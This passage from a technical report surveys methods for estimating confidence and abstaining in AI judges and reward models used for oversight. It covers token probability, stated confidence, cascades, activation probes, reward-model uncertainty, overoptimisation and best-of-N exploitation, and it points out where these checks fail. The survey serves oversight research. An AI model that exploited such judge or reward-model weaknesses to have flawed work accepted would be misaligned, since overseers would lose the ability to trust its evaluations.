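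The new labels can also show that uncertainty estimates are misleading. Zhou and Lin gave more weight to whichever model had the lower uncertainty, as estimated by a fit to the old data. When the models were trained on houses in southern California and tested on houses in the north, this weighting increased the error by about 50% compared with a plain average. The gate itself has no strict guarantee, because its bound is only approximate for a sample of 92.

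### When the right answers change

In concept drift, the rule that connects inputs to right answers changes over time, though the inputs may look the same as before. Distance and confidence scores cannot detect this change from the inputs alone. For example, if a company changes its grading rules, an old evaluator will still give a response the same score with the same confidence, even if the response should now fail.

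*A Decision-Based Dynamic Ensemble Selection Method for Concept Drift* (Albuquerque, Costa and colleagues, 2019) adapts dynamic selection to this problem. The system maintains 11 groups of ten decision trees, and the group with the highest running accuracy classifies each new input. The system then receives the true label and uses it to update the accuracy record. A drift detector monitors the errors, and when they rise enough, the system replaces all 11 groups.

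They tested this on ten artificial streams with nine changes each. In two of the streams, the classes swapped places at every change. The method raised nine false alarms, while three other systems raised 25, 178 and 333. But it missed 26 of the 90 changes, while the system with 178 false alarms missed only 16. It was the most accurate of the four systems on three of the four real datasets and tied on the other.

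This method changes its selection over time but not between inputs, because it uses each group's overall record and ignores the neighbourhood of the new input. Albuquerque and colleagues argue that neighbourhoods can mislead, but they did not compare their method with Dynse, an earlier system that selects by neighbourhood under drift. Their method also needs the right answer after every prediction. In sales forecasting that answer soon arrives, but an overseer has trusted grades for only some of the work. Labels on a random sample could still reveal a drop in accuracy, though more slowly.

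### From images and tables to text

Some of these findings apply to language-model judges because they are counterexamples. The LabelMe result shows that an input can be close to the training data and still be likely to produce an error, and a confidence threshold can become too loose on new data. Neither failure is specific to images, so a method that relies on familiarity or confidence needs evidence from text to rule them out for text.

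The sizes of the effects are less likely to transfer. An image classifier learns its internal representation from the same task and classes it is tested on, whereas a judge's representation comes from general training on text and may not separate a valid proof from a nearly identical invalid one. A judge's training data are also much harder to define. Deep-KNN can search all the images a classifier trained on, but a judge's developer would usually have to measure distance from a small calibration set, and a proof far from that set may still resemble something in the judge's original training. Zhou and Lin used mainly tabular data and leave high-dimensional inputs to future work, so their range of 128 to 256 labels does not establish how many labels grading proofs would need.

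The question-answering experiment is closer to this report's problem, but its answers are short and easy to check against a reference. Labelling the new images also takes little effort, since a cartoon dog is easy to recognize as a dog. By contrast, an expert may need hours to grade a research proof, and a second expert may disagree.

Cameras and seasons also do not change in response to a classifier's mistakes, so these experiments do not cover the feedback that arises when a language model trains against a reward model.

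## Experiments with language-model judges that may abstain

Researchers can gauge a language-model judge's confidence in more ways than an image classifier's. They can read the probability it assigns to its verdict, ask it how sure it is, prompt it several times and compare the results, look for contradictions in its written reasoning, or examine its internal activations. Experiments have tested how well these signals separate right verdicts from wrong ones, and how many verdicts a system can then accept. A verdict usually counts as right if it matches a human label.

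### Token probability

Before a language model writes each token (a word or part of a word), it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. If a judge has to answer "A" or "B" and its logits for these tokens are 2.2 and 0, softmax over the two gives A a probability of 0.90. This is the judge's confidence in A, and it can be read without calling the model again.

This signal ranked the verdicts of 2024 judges moderately well. Jung and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.73 for GPT-4 Turbo on TL;DR, a set of summary comparisons, and 0.64 on AlpacaEval, a set of chat comparisons. The much smaller Mistral-7B scored 0.46 on AlpacaEval, slightly worse than guessing. In the SCOPE experiments, Badshah and colleagues found AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.80 for three Qwen2.5 models and Llama-3.1-70B on three benchmarks. The probabilities also tended to be too high, and GPT-4 Turbo's expected calibration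 error was about 0.2 on both TL;DR and AlpacaEval.

The signal in a verdict's probability can vanish when the judge writes an analysis first. In *VERDI*, a paper from the job site Indeed, Qi, Dantsev and Sun (2026) studied judges that return an analysis and a verdict in a fixed format. With GPT-4.1-mini, a 2025 model, at least 99.4% of the verdict probabilities were above 0.999. Their AUROC was 0.37 on SummEval (summaries of news articles), 0.52 on FEVER (claims checked against Wikipedia) and 0.51 on SciFact (claims checked against biomedical abstracts). A likely reason is that the analysis has already settled the verdict, so the probability measures how well the verdict fits the preceding text rather than whether the analysis is sound.

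On three Qwen3.5 models, Qi and colleagues found that token probabilities were higher on errors than on correct verdicts, with an AUROC of 0.32 to 0.49. Reversing the ranking would raise an AUROC of 0.32 to 0.68, but a user needs labelled examples to know to do this. Some providers also withhold the probabilities. As of March 2026, Anthropic did not return them for its Claude models, and OpenAI did not return them for its reasoning models when reasoning was on.

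### Stated confidence

The simplest alternative is to have the judge output a confidence score, which works with any model. In Jung and colleagues' tests, GPT-4 Turbo's scores had an AUROC of 0.55 on both datasets. Badshah and colleagues tested four judges on three benchmarks, and all 12 AUROCs fell between 0.45 and 0.50.

A judge's stated confidence can be well calibrated and still not distinguish its correct verdicts from its errors. Llama-3.1-70B was right on 87% of RewardBench comparisons, and its stated confidence had a calibration error of only 0.06. But the AUROC of that confidence was 0.49, about chance, so it matched the model's average accuracy but didn't help identify the errors.

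Newer models do much better. In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) asked judges to write a probability for each permitted verdict. For GPT-6 Astra, the AUROC was 0.89 on RewardBench, 0.83 on HaluEval and 0.91 on JudgeBench. HaluEval tests whether evidence supports an answer, while JudgeBench presents two answers to a hard question, one of which is objectively wrong. The JudgeBench figure depends on just 24 errors. Still, the results from 2024 models don't show that stated confidence is useless in general.

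Asking a model to abstain when unsure is a different matter. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, tested this on answering questions, not on judging. Each prompt offered 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −λ for a wrong answer. The best policy is to answer only if

confidence ≥ λ / (1 + λ),

which is Chow's rule with an abstention cost of 1 / (1 + λ). A penalty of 10 calls for a confidence of at least 0.91, and a penalty of 100 for 0.99. The models almost never abstained, even at the highest penalties.

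Wang and colleagues then applied the formula themselves, using the confidence the models stated. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, this improved the average score of all ten models at penalties of 10 or more. GPT-5-mini's score, scaled by the penalty, rose from −0.54 to −0.09. But all ten scores were still negative, so abstaining on every question would have scored higher. A system should therefore set the threshold outside the model and calibrate it on labelled data, instead of relying on an instruction in the prompt or trusting the stated confidence as it is.

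### Agreement among simulated annotators

Jung and colleagues estimate confidence by imitating a group of human annotators. They show the judge the same comparison N times, each time after K examples of one annotator's past choices, and average the probabilities:

c(x) = max_y (1/N) · Σ_j p(y | x, examples from annotator j).

If three simulated annotators give response A probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, the confidence in A is 0.70.

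With five annotators and five examples each, GPT-4 Turbo's AUROC rose from 0.64 to 0.72 on AlpacaEval and from 0.73 to 0.76 on TL;DR. Its calibration error fell to 0.10 and 0.04, respectively. The researchers then replaced the annotators' choices with random ones. On AlpacaEval, the AUROC was still 0.71, so most of the gain there came from averaging over varied prompts rather than from imitating people. On TL;DR, random choices gave 0.73, no better than a single prompt, so the gain there depended on the annotators' actual choices.

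The advantage did not hold when Badshah and colleagues tried simulated annotators with two other judges, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B. The AUROC was 0.59 to 0.69, lower than for plain token probability in all six comparisons. They counted votes instead of averaging probabilities, which may explain part of the difference. Five votes between two responses allow only three levels of confidence (0.6, 0.8 and 1), so many verdicts have the same confidence.

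Jung and colleagues also checked which cases the system left undecided by collecting three to five human labels for each Chatbot Arena comparison. On average, 90% of the annotators chose the majority's response where the system gave a verdict, and 82% where it abstained. Some abstentions were therefore on comparisons with no clear winner, which a stronger judge could not settle either.

### Swapping the order of the responses

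Judges often favour a response because of its position. SCOPE's uncertainty score corrects for this by asking about the same pair in both orders. If p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that the judge gives response A when A comes first and second, the score is

p̄ = (p₁ + p₂) / 2

s = −[p̄ · log p̄ + (1 − p̄) · log(1 − p̄)].

A judge that gives A a probability of 0.95 when A is shown first and 0.25 when it is shown second has an average of 0.60 and an uncertainty of 0.67, close to the maximum of 0.69. With 0.95 and 0.85, the average is 0.90 and the uncertainty is 0.33. The uncertainty always falls as the average p̄ moves away from 0.5, so the logarithms don't affect the ranking and any improvement must come from asking the second question.

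The size of the improvement depends on the judge. For Qwen2.5-14B on MT-Bench, the AUROC rose from 0.70 to 0.78, but for Llama-3.1-70B it rose by at most 0.01 on any benchmark. Li and colleagues found the same pattern in newer models. Averaging over both orders raised the AUROC from 0.82 to 0.91 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which often changed its verdict when the order was swapped, despite stating a confidence of 0.9 or more. Averaging made no real difference for JEV, which rarely changed such confident verdicts.

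With a target error rate of 10%, SCOPE accepted 89% of Qwen2.5-14B's verdicts on RewardBench and 98% of Qwen2.5-32B's, and the average error rate stayed just under the target. The high coverage is not very impressive, since the judges were already right on 87% and 89% of all comparisons and SCOPE had to remove only a few errors. The researchers also left out ties, which occur in real comparisons.

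### Checking the judge's reasoning

VERDI checks for contradictions between a judge's analysis and its verdict. The judge is prompted to list the claims in a text, check each against a source document, and combine the results into a verdict. A program then computes three signals from the analysis, without calling the judge again.

*Step-verdict alignment* is the share of reasoning-step conclusions that support the final verdict. *Claim-level margin* is the share of claims on the majority side. *Evidence grounding* is the share of quoted text that appears in the source, with longer quotations counting for more. If four of five conclusions support the verdict, five of six claims are on the same side, and 30 of 40 quoted words appear in the source, the signals are 0.80, 0.83 and 0.75.

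A logistic regression combines these signals with simple counts, such as the length of the analysis and the number of hedging words. The resulting confidence score had an AUROC of 0.72 on SummEval, 0.74 on FEVER and 0.91 on SciFact with GPT-4.1-mini. Across the three benchmarks, the AUROC ranged from 0.66 to 0.80 with the newer GPT-5.4-mini and from 0.56 to 0.70 with the Qwen3.5 models.

Much of this may come from the number of words such as "not" and "never" rather than from contradictions. That count alone had an AUROC of 0.72 on FEVER. An analysis that refutes a claim naturally contains more of these words, so the count may partly indicate which verdict the judge gave. Judges can be more accurate on one verdict than on the other.

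Qi and colleagues also tested VERDI on Indeed's production system, which generates text from job postings and résumés. Judges check the text against yes-or-no rubrics, each with about 476 human-labelled examples. The table gives AUROC values.

| Rubric | Token probability, GPT-4.1-mini | Stated confidence, GPT-4.1-mini | VERDI, GPT-4.1-mini | VERDI, GPT-5.4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution present | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
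| Attribution accurate | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.83 | 0.73 |
| Job details accurate | 0.71 | – | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| Skills relevant | 0.84 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| Logically plausible | 0.91 | – | 0.91 | 0.77 |
| Grammar | 1.00 | – | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Overpromising | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.46 | – |

VERDI did best where the judge had to compare facts with a document, and did slightly worse than guessing on overpromising, which has more to do with tone. Some of the high values are based on very few errors. For example, GPT-5.4-mini was right on 99.6% of the 471 attribution examples, so the 0.90 in the first row depends on about two mistakes.

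On job details, sending the least certain 23% of GPT-5.4-mini's verdicts for review would catch 88% of its errors. The remaining verdicts would be 97% accurate, compared with 84% for the full set. In some of these cases, low confidence may indicate a wrong label rather than a wrong verdict. When stricter checks reduced GPT-4.1-mini's agreement with the job-detail labels from 96% to 82%, Qi and colleagues attributed the drop to outdated labels, and a review confirmed 67 such labels across the system.

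### Learning to rank verdicts

Fixed signals can rank verdicts in the wrong order, so Jin, Tao and colleagues (2026) train a small neural network to rank them in *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement*. They start from simulated annotators but prompt the judge with every non-empty subset of each annotator's examples. Three annotators with three examples each give 21 subsets and so 21 probabilities, which the network converts into a confidence between 0 and 1.

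Training uses pairs of verdicts, one that matched the human label and one that did not. The network makes an error on a pair if

C(matching verdict) < C(non-matching verdict) + γ,

where γ is a margin. With γ = 0.1, confidences of 0.80 and 0.75 count as an error even though they are in the right order. With γ = 0, the error rate is the share of pairs in the wrong order, which is 1 minus the AUROC, apart from ties.

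Jin and colleagues prove that the error rate on new pairs is at most the training error at margin γ plus a penalty that shrinks as γ grows. A larger γ also makes the training error harder to reduce, so they adjust γ during training. They report that the learned confidence ranked verdicts better than the usual signals and met target agreement levels more often. The proof assumes that training pairs are independent, but pairs that share a labelled verdict are not.

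### Reading the judge's activations

Xu, Mohd Razak and colleagues (2026), in *VERA*, take confidence from inside the judge. They record the activations h(x) at one layer just before the judge gives its verdict. For each possible verdict c, they compute the difference between two averages from labelled examples:

v_c = mean of h when verdict c was right − mean of h when verdict c was wrong.

The confidence score for a new input is the cosine similarity between h(x) and the v_c for the judge's verdict. The score is high when the activations point in the direction associated with correct verdicts.

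Using a separate direction for each verdict is important. If a judge's A verdicts are right 90% of the time and its B verdicts 60% of the time, As make up a larger share of the right verdicts than of the wrong ones, so a single direction would partly just distinguish A from B. For an untrained Qwen3-8B judge on human comparisons from MT-Bench, one shared direction had an AUROC of 0.53, compared with 0.71 for separate directions.

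In the same setting, token probability scored 0.64 and stated confidence scored 0.57. After Xu and colleagues trained the model as a judge, VERA lost its advantage, and both VERA and token probability scored 0.73. VERA thus seems most useful for a general model that has not been trained as a judge.

The directions also transfer unevenly. When Xu and colleagues built them from one training collection and applied them to five other benchmarks, the average AUROC was 0.68, against 0.69 for token probability. Using labels from each new benchmark raised the average to 0.73. Nearly all of that gain came from two benchmarks, especially LLMBar, which tests whether a response follows its instructions. AUROC on LLMBar rose from 0.57 to 0.75. Results with these labels are somewhat optimistic because the researchers also used them to choose the best layer. They used the score to decide which errors to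 emphasise in further training and did not measure coverage at a target error rate.

### Passing doubtful cases to a stronger judge

A cascade gives each input to a cheap judge first and calls a stronger one only if the cheap judge's confidence is too low. Jung and colleagues used Mistral-7B, then GPT-3.5 Turbo, then GPT-4 Turbo, each with a calibrated confidence threshold. On TL;DR, the cascade gave a verdict on 55.7% of the comparisons and met its 90% target about as often as the theorem requires.

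On Chatbot Arena, GPT-4 Turbo without abstention agreed with the human label 78% of the time. With a target of 85% agreement, the cascade averaged 85.8% and covered 63.2% of the comparisons, and GPT-4 Turbo gave only 17.5% of the cascade's verdicts. But running five simulated annotators made the cascade cost 2.8 times as much as calling GPT-4 Turbo once per comparison. With one annotator, the cost fell to 0.66 of a call, less than a quarter as much, and coverage fell by 2.3 points to 60.9%.

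Even the cheaper version cost slightly more per accepted verdict than one GPT-4 Turbo call (0.66 / 0.61 = 1.08), so it improved agreement but didn't save money. With a target of 80%, it saved money, covering 77.6% at 0.22 of the cost. A cascade without GPT-4 covered 68.3% at 0.13 of the cost.

#### A cascade with GPT-6

Li and colleagues ran a similar test with judges from 2026. Their first judge is JEV, a commercial model from TypeSafe AI that returns a probability for each allowed verdict without writing text. It answers in 0.15 seconds and costs $0.044 per 1,000 judgments, compared with $12.18 for GPT-6 Astra. JEV nearly matches GPT-6 Astra when a judge can reach the verdict just by reading the text, but trails it by 14 points on mathematics and 28 on logic puzzles.

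JEV judges each of the 1,500 RewardBench pairs in both orders. Its confidence, averaged over the two orders, is at least 0.9 on 1,130 pairs, and it gets 20 of those wrong. GPT-6 judges the other 370 and gets 73 wrong. The cascade costs about $4.64 and makes 93 errors, while GPT-6 alone would cost $18.27 and make 112.

This cascade always gives a verdict, although GPT-6 is wrong on a fifth of the pairs it receives. In oversight, the second judge should be able to abstain too. Suppose GPT-6 has its own confidence threshold, passes it on 250 of the 370 pairs, and gets 20 of those 250 wrong. The 250 and the 20 are invented, but the rest of the table follows from Li and colleagues' counts and average prices.

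| Stage | Pairs judged | Cost | Verdicts accepted | Errors among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JEV, both orders | 1,500 | $0.13 | 1,130 | 20 |
| GPT-6 | 370 | $4.51 | 250 | 20 |
| Both stages | 1,500 | $4.64 | 1,380 | 40 |

The cascade covers 92% of pairs with a selective error rate of 2.9%, compared with 6.2% when it accepts everything. A person would need ten hours to judge the remaining 120 pairs at five minutes each, which costs far more than all the model calls, so lower coverage can easily cancel out the saving from a cheaper judge.

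The cost of a two-stage cascade, relative to using the second judge alone, is roughly

C₁ / C₂ + e,

where C₁ and C₂ are the costs of the two judges per input and e is the share escalated. For JEV, the first term is under 1%, so nearly everything depends on e. GPT-4.1 mini is also cheap, but its confidence justified accepting only 8% of JudgeBench pairs, and the cascade cost 98% as much as GPT-6 alone.

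#### Choosing the threshold

Li and colleagues first fixed a threshold of 0.9 on 96 labelled pairs and applied it to new pairs from the same two benchmarks. They then tested live on two new sets where JEV is weak: PPE, which covers knowledge, mathematics, code and instruction following, and a part of JudgeBench with answers from a different model. They chose a threshold for each new set using 100 of its labels.

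| Test pairs | Threshold | JEV alone | GPT-6 alone | Cascade | Escalated | Cost relative to GPT-6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench (1,340) | 0.90 | 92.8% | 92.4% | 93.7% | 25% | 27% |
| JudgeBench, GPT-4o answers (270) | 0.90 | 81.3% | 93.0% | 92.2% | 65% | 67% |
| PPE (400) | 0.95 | 78.2% | 88.2% | 88.2% | 68% | 69% |
| JudgeBench, Claude answers (170) | 0.99 | 70.9% | 94.7% | 94.7% | 89% | 91% |

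The cascade matched or nearly matched GPT-6's accuracy on all four sets, but saved little where JEV was weak. The original threshold would also have worked fairly well on the two new sets, losing 0.5 points. JEV was less confident on the harder questions, so the same threshold escalated 60% of the pairs, up from 31% on the earlier sets.

A small calibration set that mixes benchmarks can produce a threshold that works poorly on one of them. When GPT-5.6 Sol replaced GPT-6 as the second judge, the same 96 pairs led to a threshold of 0.7. The cascade then scored 0.8 points higher than GPT-5.6 on RewardBench but 4.8 points lower on JudgeBench, which had supplied only 32 of the calibration pairs.

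For the live test, Li and colleagues therefore used a stricter rule. On each calibration pair, d is 1 if only the cascade is right, −1 if only the stronger judge is right, and 0 otherwise. A threshold qualifies if

d̄ − 1.645 · s / √n ≥ −0.02,

where d̄ is the average of d and s its standard deviation. In repeated draws of about 100 labels, this rule lost more than two points of accuracy about 5% of the time, compared with about 45% for a rule that only looked at d̄. It is still approximate. If the cascade and the stronger judge do equally well on all 100 pairs, s is zero and the threshold passes, although a cascade that loses on 3% of pairs would produce such a sample about one time in 20.

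#### Errors that both judges make

Escalation can't fix an error that the stronger judge also makes. On JudgeBench, GPT-6 was also wrong on 15 of JEV's 75 errors. JEV's confidence was exactly 1 on 2,332 items from three benchmarks, and the two judges were both right or both wrong on all but two of them. JEV disagreed with the label on about 50 of these items, and GPT-6 would have confirmed nearly all of those verdicts. A cascade can keep the stronger judge's accuracy at a lower price, but it offers little protection against mistakes that both models make confidently.

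### Retrieving evidence and judging again

When a judge is unsure because it lacks a fact, a web search can help more than a second opinion. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026) have a judge decide whether an answer to a factual question is correct. If the judge's uncertainty is above one threshold, the system adds the top three search results to the prompt and asks again. If the new uncertainty is above a second threshold, the system abstains.

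The experiments tested four small judges from the Qwen3 and Llama-3.1 families on 2,000 questions from each of four collections. The table gives the coverage for Qwen3-8B judging another copy of itself.

| Questions | Judge alone, 20% error target | With retrieval, 20% target | With retrieval, 10% target |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 59% | 100% | 63% |
| PopQA | 3% | 100% | 87% |
| Natural Questions | 7% | 82% | 2% |
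| HotpotQA | 5% | 74% | 4% |

Retrieval made a large difference at the 20% target, but that target allows one accepted verdict in five to be wrong. At a 5% target, coverage fell to 12% on TriviaQA and to zero on PopQA and HotpotQA. Retrieval also increased the judge's uncertainty in 14% to 29% of cases, so the second threshold is necessary.

The average error rate stayed at or below the target in every setting. Badshah and colleagues prove their bound for a fixed pair of thresholds, but their main procedure searches many pairs on one calibration set, so it may pick a pair that did well there by luck, the problem described earlier. They also report a stricter version that corrects for the search. A second weakness is that the labels came from another small model, Qwen2.5-7B, which compared each answer with a reference, so an error here means a disagreement with that model.

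### Where confidence stops tracking errors

All these systems assume that verdicts with higher confidence are more often right. Across three benchmarks, this was broadly true of JEV, which was right on 55% of items with a confidence below 0.6 and on 98% of those with a confidence of 1. But with GPT-4 as the judge, Jin and colleagues found that agreement with humans sometimes fell as confidence rose from one band to the next, both for token probability and for simulated annotators. They regard this as a weakness in the guarantee of Jung and colleagues, although an uneven curve only reduces the coverage of fixed-sequence testing and doesn't make it invalid.

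JEV's confidence was a less reliable guide to correctness on some kinds of work. On RM-Bench, which varies the style of right and wrong answers, its error rate at a confidence of 0.9 or more was 1.5% when the better answer was more elaborate and 7.9% when the worse answer was more elaborate. Raising the threshold to 0.99 reduced the latter rate to 1.4%, but meant escalating 76% of these pairs. On questions about explicit formatting instructions, JEV's AUROC was only 0.57.

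The judges failed most clearly when they had to check general responses for false statements without a reference. JEV, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-5.4 agreed with the human labels on 54%, 54% and 56% of these responses, while their average confidence was 0.91, 0.94 and 0.96. JEV's AUROC was 0.50, so no threshold on its confidence could have separated its right verdicts from its wrong ones.

Faulty labels can also make a judge's confidence look less reliable than it is, because correct verdicts get counted as confident errors. A member of Li's team reviewed 26 HaluEval answers on which both JEV and GPT-6 were marked wrong, and found that the evidence didn't support the label on 24 of them.

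### What changed between calibration and testing

Most of these studies, including the main tests of SCOPE, calibrate and test on random parts of the same data. Several also test under conditions that differ from those used for calibration.

| Study | Main test | Change tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jung and colleagues | Random splits | Different models being judged | Target still met in at least 90% of splits |
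| Qi and colleagues | Cross-validation within each dataset | Weights moved to another dataset | AUROC of 0.76 at best, mostly 0.63 or less |
| Xu and colleagues | Directions from one collection, tested on others | Labels from the new benchmark added | Average AUROC up from 0.68 to 0.73 |
| Li and colleagues | New pairs from the same benchmarks | Two new sets, with 100 labels from each | GPT-6's accuracy kept, at 76% of its cost |
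| Badshah and colleagues, retrieval | Random splits | New web searches three months later | Error rate still below the target |

Jung and colleagues changed the models being judged but kept the same source of questions, and the change did little harm. VERDI's weights were applied to a different kind of text, such as news summaries instead of encyclopedia claims, and most transferred poorly. Li and colleagues avoided this problem by collecting new labels, which is practical if 100 labels are affordable.

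The judge can also change. Qi and colleagues moved VERDI's weights from one judge model to another and got an AUROC of 0.66 to 0.69. An update can also undo an existing ability. When Xu and colleagues trained their Qwen3-8B judge further on chat comparisons, it improved on all four of their main benchmarks, but its accuracy on safety questions fell from 81% to 50%. An estimate of the old judge's competence on those questions would have been badly wrong for the updated one, so a system has to recalibrate after each update.

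## Experiments with reward models, on fixed tests and during training

A judge provides several clues to its confidence, including token probabilities and written reasoning, whereas a standard reward model outputs only a score for each response. The Bradley-Terry formula converts the gap between two scores into a probability that one response is better, but a wrong score produces a wrong probability. Researchers have tested how accurate this probability is on unfamiliar text, and have built reward models that output an uncertainty with each score. Most of these tests use fixed collections of responses. Training is a harder test because it pushes the language model toward responses that score highly, and so tends to produce ones that the reward model overrates.

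### Translated and scrambled text

In *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) ran an early test on one small reward model trained to compare English summaries. They machine-translated the prompts, the responses or both into French, Spanish and German.

| Prompt | Responses | Accuracy | Expected calibration error |
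|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 0.15 |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 0.11 |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 0.20 |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 0.20 |

Translating the responses did more harm than translating the prompts. Even when the prompts were random words, accuracy fell less than the researchers expected. The model may have judged the summaries partly by how they read, without checking them against the text they summarised.

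LeVine and colleagues also scrambled the text by inserting, deleting or replacing words at random. When they scrambled the responses lightly, accuracy fell faster than confidence, so the model became overconfident. With heavy scrambling, confidence fell too, and the model was better calibrated than on the original English. Good calibration doesn't show that the model can judge heavily scrambled text, because a model that guesses and reports a confidence of 0.5 is also well calibrated. Confidence was most misleading on moderately unfamiliar responses, and the translated responses behaved much like those with about 15% of their words changed.

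To detect unfamiliar text, the researchers adapted the energy score from image classification. For two responses with scores r₁ and r₂, it is

E = −log(e^(r₁) + e^(r₂)),

and a high value is supposed to indicate unfamiliar text. Its AUROC for telling translated responses from English ones was 0.73, and for translated prompts it was 0.63. (These figures measure how well the score recognises a translation, not how well it finds wrong verdicts.)

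Adding 5 to both scores lowers the energy by 5 but leaves the preference unchanged, so training on comparisons doesn't determine the overall level of the energy. This weakness in the formula matters more when the reward model is used to train a language model. If the language model starts producing a kind of response that the reward model badly overrates, the high scores will lower the energy, and the response will be classed as familiar.

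### Attaching an uncertainty to a reward

Other methods build the uncertainty into the reward model. *RewardUQ* describes them in a common form. The model returns a reward r and an uncertainty u for each response, and the interval r ± k·u, where the constant k scales the width, should contain the true reward.

The most common method is an ensemble. Several reward models score the response, and r and u are the mean and standard deviation of their scores. Because training many complete models takes a lot of compute, the members often share one language model and differ only in their output heads or in adapters, small sets of extra weights that modify the model's layers. Dropout imitates an ensemble with a single model by repeatedly switching off random parts of its final representation and measuring how much the reward varies.

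A *Bayesian last layer* keeps the language model fixed and treats only the weights of the final layer as uncertain. If z is the embedding of a prompt and response (the list of numbers that the language model passes to its final layer), the reward is r = θᵀz and the uncertainty is

u = √(zᵀ H⁻¹ z), where H = λI + Σᵢ wᵢ (zᵢ⁺ − zᵢ⁻)(zᵢ⁺ − zᵢ⁻)ᵀ.

Here zᵢ⁺ and zᵢ⁻ are the embeddings of the preferred and rejected responses in training pair i, wᵢ is largest for close comparisons, and λI represents how uncertain the weights were before training. RewardUQ leaves out the wᵢ to save computation. H measures how much the training pairs differed in each direction. Suppose an embedding has two numbers, and H has 100 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The embedding (1, 0) then has an uncertainty of 0.1 and (0, 1) has 1, because the training pairs differed much more in the first direction.

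A reward model can also predict the variance of its reward, using a second output trained on the preference data. RewardUQ lists *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model* (2024) as an example of this approach but does not test it. Predicted variance mainly captures disagreement between raters, so it can be low for a response unlike anything in the training data.

Comparisons leave a common amount in the scores undetermined, which is a problem for all of these methods too. Two ensemble members could agree on every comparison and still score the same response 1 and 101, so their standard deviation would be very large despite this agreement. RewardUQ prevents this by adding a small penalty, (r⁺ + r⁻)², that pulls the scores of each training pair towards opposite sides of zero, a step it calls crucial and often overlooked. The Bayesian last layer has a milder form of the problem. Features that both responses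 share, such as the topic of the prompt, cancel out of H, so u can be large for each response even when the comparison between them is well determined.

### Four methods on a fixed benchmark

RewardUQ, published in February 2026, compares ensembles of heads, ensembles of adapters, dropout and a Bayesian last layer on RewardBench. It counts a verdict as confident if the intervals of the two responses don't overlap, and ranks the methods by

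score = CT / (T + 0.2F) − CF / (F + 0.2T),

where T and F are the numbers of right and wrong verdicts, and CT and CF are the numbers of confident ones among them.

This score favours methods that are often confident. Suppose a reward model is right on 800 of 1,000 pairs. A cautious method that is confident on 400 of the right verdicts and 40 of the wrong ones scores 0.37, and 9% of its confident verdicts are wrong. A bolder method that is confident on 720 of the right verdicts and 120 of the wrong ones scores 0.52, but 14% of its confident verdicts are wrong. An overseer with a target error rate of 10% should choose the cautious method, even though it scores lower.

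The Bayesian last layer scored highest in most settings, but the ensemble of heads scored higher when trained on UltraFeedback, the smallest of the three training sets. The starting model mattered more than the method. Methods that keep the language model fixed did considerably better when that model had already been through reward training, but when they started from a general model, they did worse than adapters and dropout, which adjust the model itself.

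The gains also shrank as the models grew. RewardUQ attributes this to larger models being overconfident, which its score penalises. Its calibration results complicate that explanation, because smaller models were also slightly overconfident in the few cases where they gave a probability far from 0.5.

RewardUQ leaves out training because many other factors affect the outcome of a training run. A good rank therefore shows that a method's intervals suit a fixed collection of responses, but not that they would widen as a language model's responses moved away from that collection.

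### What a search for high scores finds

The language model in training is called the policy. Reinforcement learning usually maximises

average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀),

where the KL divergence measures how far the policy π has moved from the original model π₀, and β sets the price of moving. The best possible policy under this objective is

π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β).

Because training weights each response by exp(score/β), reward model errors on a small share of responses can have a large effect. Suppose 1% of the original model's responses are bad but receive a score of 3, while all others score 0. Bad responses then make up 17% of the trained policy's responses with β = 1, 80% with β = 0.5, and 99.9% with β = 0.25. In a calibration set of the original model's responses, only about one in 100 would have shown this error.

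*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) derives the general relation between a reward model's errors and the damage they cause. The damage depends on e^(error/β), where β is the penalty for moving away from the original model, so it grows exponentially as the errors get larger or the penalty gets smaller.

In what researchers call overoptimisation, the reward model's score keeps rising while the quality of the responses falls. To observe this, they usually use a much larger reward model as a stand-in for human preferences and call its score the "gold" reward. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) credits Leo Gao and colleagues with establishing in 2023 that the two scores diverge as training proceeds.

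The same thing can happen without training. In best-of-N sampling, a language model writes N responses and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. If the reward model overrates 1% of responses, at least one overrated response appears in 15% of sets of 16 and in 99% of sets of 512. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, measured the effect on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Accuracy rose to 79.3% as N increased, then fell to 71.5% at N = 512.

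### Penalties for uncertainty

A natural defence is to lower the reward where the reward model is uncertain. With an ensemble, one can use the mean score, the lowest score, or the mean minus a multiple of the variance. Hahami and colleagues show that all three are versions of one formula. They imagine an adversary who may shift belief towards the pessimistic members but pays for every departure from the ensemble's actual distribution. With K members, the reward becomes

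−β · log( (1/K) · Σᵢ e^(−rᵢ/β) ).

For simplicity, the formula uses the same β as in training, though the two values could differ. A very large β gives the mean score, and a β close to zero gives the lowest score. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the formula becomes the mean minus variance/(2β).

Suppose four members score a response at 2 and the fifth scores it at −3. The mean is 1 and the variance is 5.

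| β | Reward by the full formula | Mean minus variance/(2β) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| 1 | −1.42 | −1.50 |
| 0.25 | −2.60 | −9.00 |

In the last row, the variance penalty pushes the reward far below the lowest score any member gave. The variance is also hard to estimate from a few members. With five members, its typical relative error is about 71%, so two equally uncertain responses can easily receive very different penalties.

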